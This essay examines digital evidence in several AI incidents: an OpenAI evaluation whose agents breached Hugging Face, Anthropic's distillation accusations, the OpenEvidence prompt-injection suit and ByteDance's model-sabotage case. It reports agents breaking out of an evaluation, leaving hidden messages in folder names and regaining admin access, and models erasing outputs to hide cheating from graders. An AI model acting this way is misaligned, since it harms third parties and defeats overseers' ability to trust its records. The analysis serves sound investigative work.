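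A simple text search missed some of the records because they were encoded. Base64, a common encoding, turns "token" into "dG9rZW4=", so a search for "token" finds nothing. An investigator should decode a log before searching it and keep the original next to the decoded copy. OpenAI's investigators had a related problem on their own server, where the agents left messages for one another in folder names from 8 July. Copying only the files' contents would have omitted these messages.

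Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that, as the investigation went on, Hugging Face corrected its statement of how long the attack lasted. The recovered campaign took about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems. Someone who preserved logs only for the shorter period would have lost the record of the preparations.

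The two companies' timelines do not match exactly. According to Dubach, Hugging Face gives 04:01 on 9 July as the time of the first recovered command with full administrator rights on an outside sandbox. OpenAI lists its first confirmed access of this kind, on a machine hosted by the cloud company Modal, at 11:34 that day. The companies may be describing different machines, or OpenAI may have required stronger proof before calling the access confirmed. In court, an expert would have to explain the difference.

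Fortune (2026) reports that most of the recovered actions failed. According to an account Fortune quotes, every destructive cloud command the agent sent included a setting that made it run only as a simulation. An investigator who counted commands by name alone would have reported damage that never occurred.

Hugging Face used language models to analyse the log. It first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials (passwords and access keys) within the company, so fewer people appear in the chain of custody. The original log remains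 essential, because Yun and colleagues found that models acting as analysts often state conclusions the evidence doesn't support.

### How two investigations became one

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity linked to the security evaluation. OpenAI did not yet know that this activity was connected to the break-in.

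OpenAI's investigators then found that the agents had been storing files in an account on an outside service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The investigators preserved files from this account, including Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI reported the credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

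A matching credential can be weak evidence by itself. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where other attackers could have found them too. The password for the storage account had also leaked online. The server name is stronger evidence because it belonged to a system OpenAI ran for its own research. An unrelated attacker is very unlikely to have shared all three with OpenAI's agents.

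Companies that suspect the same attacker targeted them can compare credentials without revealing them. Each company hashes the long random keys it has found and shares only the hashes.

Hugging Face could see what the attacker did, but identifying which model controlled each agent required OpenAI's records, to which Hugging Face had no access. Those records showed that an unreleased research model did most of the damage and that GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

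### Preserved storage and rebuilt machines

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the company's network. Staff traced the scanning to the evaluation and advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control.

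OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and put a rebuilt version into service. OpenAI's published timeline includes files that agents wrote to the old server as early as 20 April. Without the preserved storage, investigators might have had to reconstruct those weeks from other logs.

After connecting the two incidents, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised. It also began rebuilding a whole cluster, along with its database and storage. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines too. Rebuilding machines is a sensible way to remove an intruder, but it also removes any traces that nobody has copied. OpenAI's description of its response does not mention copying them, though its staff may have done so.

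Leaving evidence on a live system is also dangerous. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used it to regain administrator access. Investigators should copy such material to isolated storage, then remove it from the live system.

OpenAI stopped using the research model on 25 July and moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage. OpenAI can therefore still rerun the model, but anyone else would need its permission.

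OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning its models wrote during training and testing. Some models had tried to hide cheating from automated graders by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs, and they described these attempts openly in their reasoning. OpenAI also observed attempts to falsify the record of tool use, but none affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. This supports keeping logs out of an agent's reach, although OpenAI might not have noticed an attempt that fully succeeded.

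### Which findings outsiders checked

| Finding | Who held the evidence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| The two incidents were one | Both companies | Each compared its records with the other's |
| Artifactory had previously unknown flaws | OpenAI | JFrog, which makes Artifactory, worked with OpenAI to reproduce them |
| The models' behaviour during the incident | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, assessed it |
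| Key findings of OpenAI's investigation | OpenAI | The security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI had engaged, helped validate them |

Breached.Company reports that four accounts published between 21 July and 26 August, by OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog, and METR with Redwood, agree on the forensics. It also reports that METR and Redwood worked on site and took no payment.

These checks differ in strength. Hugging Face had its own evidence, and JFrog could test the flaws in its own software. METR and Redwood had no financial stake in the result, but the records they assessed came from OpenAI. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, and American courts often let companies keep work done for their lawyers confidential.

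Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but no court appears to have ruled on the evidence. A court would probably want the original logs and their chain of custody, since a published timeline contains only selected events.

### Large-scale extraction from Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through model extraction, which it calls distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it reported that the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

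| Company | Exchanges | Signals Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

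Anthropic used request metadata (the technical details that accompany a query) and compared internet addresses. In some cases, it also received confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary customer could easily reach, so the evidence lies mainly in patterns across accounts. For example, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Many customers try a new model on its first day, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it is stronger if the accounts also shared infrastructure and asked similar questions.

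Anthropic published its conclusions and totals but not the logs behind them, so outsiders cannot check how it separated extraction from ordinary use. This matters because the companies allegedly reached Claude through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction with other customers' requests. In such a case, an IP address might identify the reseller but not the customer. Metadata pointing to a named employee would be much better evidence, provided nobody had forged it.

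The accused companies did not immediately respond when news organisations asked for comment. This proves little, since a company that may be sued has good reason to say nothing.

Anthropic's logs can show who asked for the answers, but not whether a company trained a model on them. The accused companies hold the training data that could settle this. Anthropic made its accusations in a public report rather than in court, so no judge could order either side to produce its records. Ownership tests for copied models could also provide evidence, though they carry a risk of false claims. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and used the report to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

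### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

OpenEvidence, an American company whose chatbot answers doctors' medical questions, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie used prompt injection to try to obtain the chatbot's system prompt. Pathway called the prompts benign and likened them to the tests companies often run on competitors' products.

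OpenEvidence relied mainly on account data and prompt logs. The account data showed that Mullie had registered in September 2024 with an identification number belonging to a medical professional in Florida. The logs contained prompts from 9 November that mixed medical questions with requests for the chatbot's instructions. OpenEvidence found the activity when it analysed many accounts in December, and later sent Pathway a sample log. If it had deleted prompts after 30 days, it might have lost the November prompts before anyone looked for them.

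Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) did not deny that the conversation took place. It argued that the case rested on one 15-minute chat, which Mullie conducted from an account in his own name. As a Canadian doctor, he had no American identification number. Pathway also pointed out that the complaint quoted his prompts but omitted the chatbot's answers, which Pathway said were variations on "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence."

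The missing answers matter because trying to obtain a secret is different from obtaining it. Pathway argued that the trade-secret law OpenEvidence had invoked applies only if someone acquires, discloses or uses the secret. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had obtained at least some confidential information, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they lack direct evidence. A full transcript could have shown whether the chatbot revealed any of its instructions in this conversation, but not whether it revealed any to other accounts. OpenEvidence suspected that Pathway had used other accounts under false names.

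An expert would also have needed the system prompt to compare with the answers. OpenEvidence had not given it to the court, even under seal, so the judge could not yet tell whether an answer had leaked part of it. A company in this position can register a time-stamped hash of the prompt early, then show the text to a court-appointed expert under a confidentiality order.

Both sides could use some of the same traces. OpenEvidence treated the entry "Haha pwned!!" as a taunt that proved hostile intent. But it also cited articles that use this exact phrase as a standard example of prompt injection, so Mullie may have copied a known test. Pathway cited a US Copyright Office report that, according to Pathway, found hostile prompts technically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. If so, an investigator has to judge a prompt by its wording and context, because the log's format does not mark it as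 an attack.

OpenEvidence asked the court to make Pathway preserve its source code, revision history and internal messages and hand them over for forensic inspection. Those records could have shown whether Pathway had used anything it learned. But in October 2025, OpenEvidence dropped the case without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that Doximity, which OpenEvidence was already suing, had bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue its allegations in the Doximity case.

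OpenEvidence settled a similar case against Veracity Health soon afterwards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). It settled with Doximity a year later, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) contrasts the Pathway case with other Massachusetts trade-secret cases that courts decided on the merits. The Pathway case therefore produced no ruling on whether prompt logs can prove an attack.

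### ByteDance's suit against a former intern

In November 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, sued its former intern Tian Keyu for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) over attacks on model training (The Star, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case*, 2024). ByteDance said Tian had tampered with code in June and July of that year because of a dispute over resources. The company said this disrupted a research project but no official projects or other business (TechNode, 2024).

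ByteDance insiders quoted in iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) said Tian initially denied responsibility and blamed another intern. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, far less than ByteDance had demanded. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reported on 13 October 2026 that ByteDance's appeal was still pending.

By then Tian had admitted part of the conduct in a podcast. Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, reports that Tian described using a program written by GPT to stop another intern's programs about five times in ten days. Tian said this was a response to the intern shutting down other people's work, and rejected the term "poisoning".

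Former colleagues soon published a dossier that contradicts this account. Five named people allege that the sabotage lasted from March 2024 until late July, according to Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026). They say it affected two projects, the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) stresses that the dossier is one side's account and that Tian had not yet publicly responded to it. The table lists some of the traces described in the dossier.

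| Alleged trace | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weights in a shared folder | Someone changed a model that LlamaGen used | Who changed it |
| Sabotage scripts in Tian's personal directory | A link to Tian | Whether anyone else could write to the directory |
| A script that replaces system files and restores their old dates | An attempt to hide changes | Whether and when someone ran it |
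| Data shuffling that depended on the current time | Why engineers couldn't reproduce the faults | Whether this was deliberate, since programmers also do it innocently |

LlamaGen's training kept failing until its lead developer downloaded a fresh copy of the model from Hugging Face, according to iFeng's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026). The team later found that someone had altered the weights in the shared copy. If anyone kept that copy, an expert could compare its matrices with the published ones and describe exactly what had changed. If the fresh download overwrote it, the court would have to rely on the engineers' recollections and any notes they made.

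The dossier also alleges that one script doubled the size of each training step while the log kept recording normal values. A hash chain cannot expose entries that were false when they were written, but using clean software to rerun the training between two saved checkpoints might have revealed the larger steps.

Goku's training failed intermittently, and engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause. According to the dossier, colleagues caught Tian in the act on 30 July. If this is true, the sabotage continued for more than four months even though skilled engineers had full access to the code and machines.

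iFeng looked into three of the named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of Goku. That gives them direct knowledge of the project, but it doesn't authenticate the files. A court would need a chain of custody for the scripts. The scripts allegedly used administrator rights, so it would also have to ask who else had those rights. Server login records from 2024 would help, provided ByteDance kept them.

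Press reports give the judgment's result but few details of the technical evidence behind it. The dossier appeared after the first judgment and covers a longer period than the one ByteDance described in 2024, so the award does not confirm the dossier's wider allegations. Tian's admission is now the strongest public evidence that Tian stopped another intern's programs, but it covers only about five incidents.

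Another Chinese case ended in a criminal conviction. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that the court sentenced an algorithm engineer named Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered Wang to pay the employer about 204,000 yuan. The offence was damaging a computer information system, so prosecutors did not need a law specific to AI.

### What company reports can show

Companies write incident reports for customers, investors and regulators as well as investigators. OpenAI, for example, says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI developed that monitoring knowing what the attack had looked like. A fairer test would use attacks the designers had never seen.

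Statements that harm their author deserve more trust. For example, OpenAI had little to gain from disclosing that its staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. American evidence law makes a related distinction, in that an opponent can use a company's statements against it without a hearsay problem, but the company would normally face a hearsay objection if it offered them in its own favour.

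The meaning of "no evidence of tampering" depends on which records someone examined. Hugging Face said it had found no such evidence in its public models, datasets and apps, and that it had verified its published software. Trusted hashes can show whether published files were changed, but a search of incomplete logs can miss an attack. A report should therefore state which systems and dates the search covered.

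Published cases cannot show how often attackers leave usable traces. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks leave good logs, and companies discover only those 10. Every published report would describe an attack with good logs, even though the other 90 left none. Companies may also keep quiet about attacks they discover but cannot explain.

The Hugging Face case is also exceptional because the operator of the attacking agents contacted the victim, preserved the models and disclosed what its records showed. An ordinary criminal would do none of this, and might delete the files in the outside storage account before anyone could connect the two investigations.
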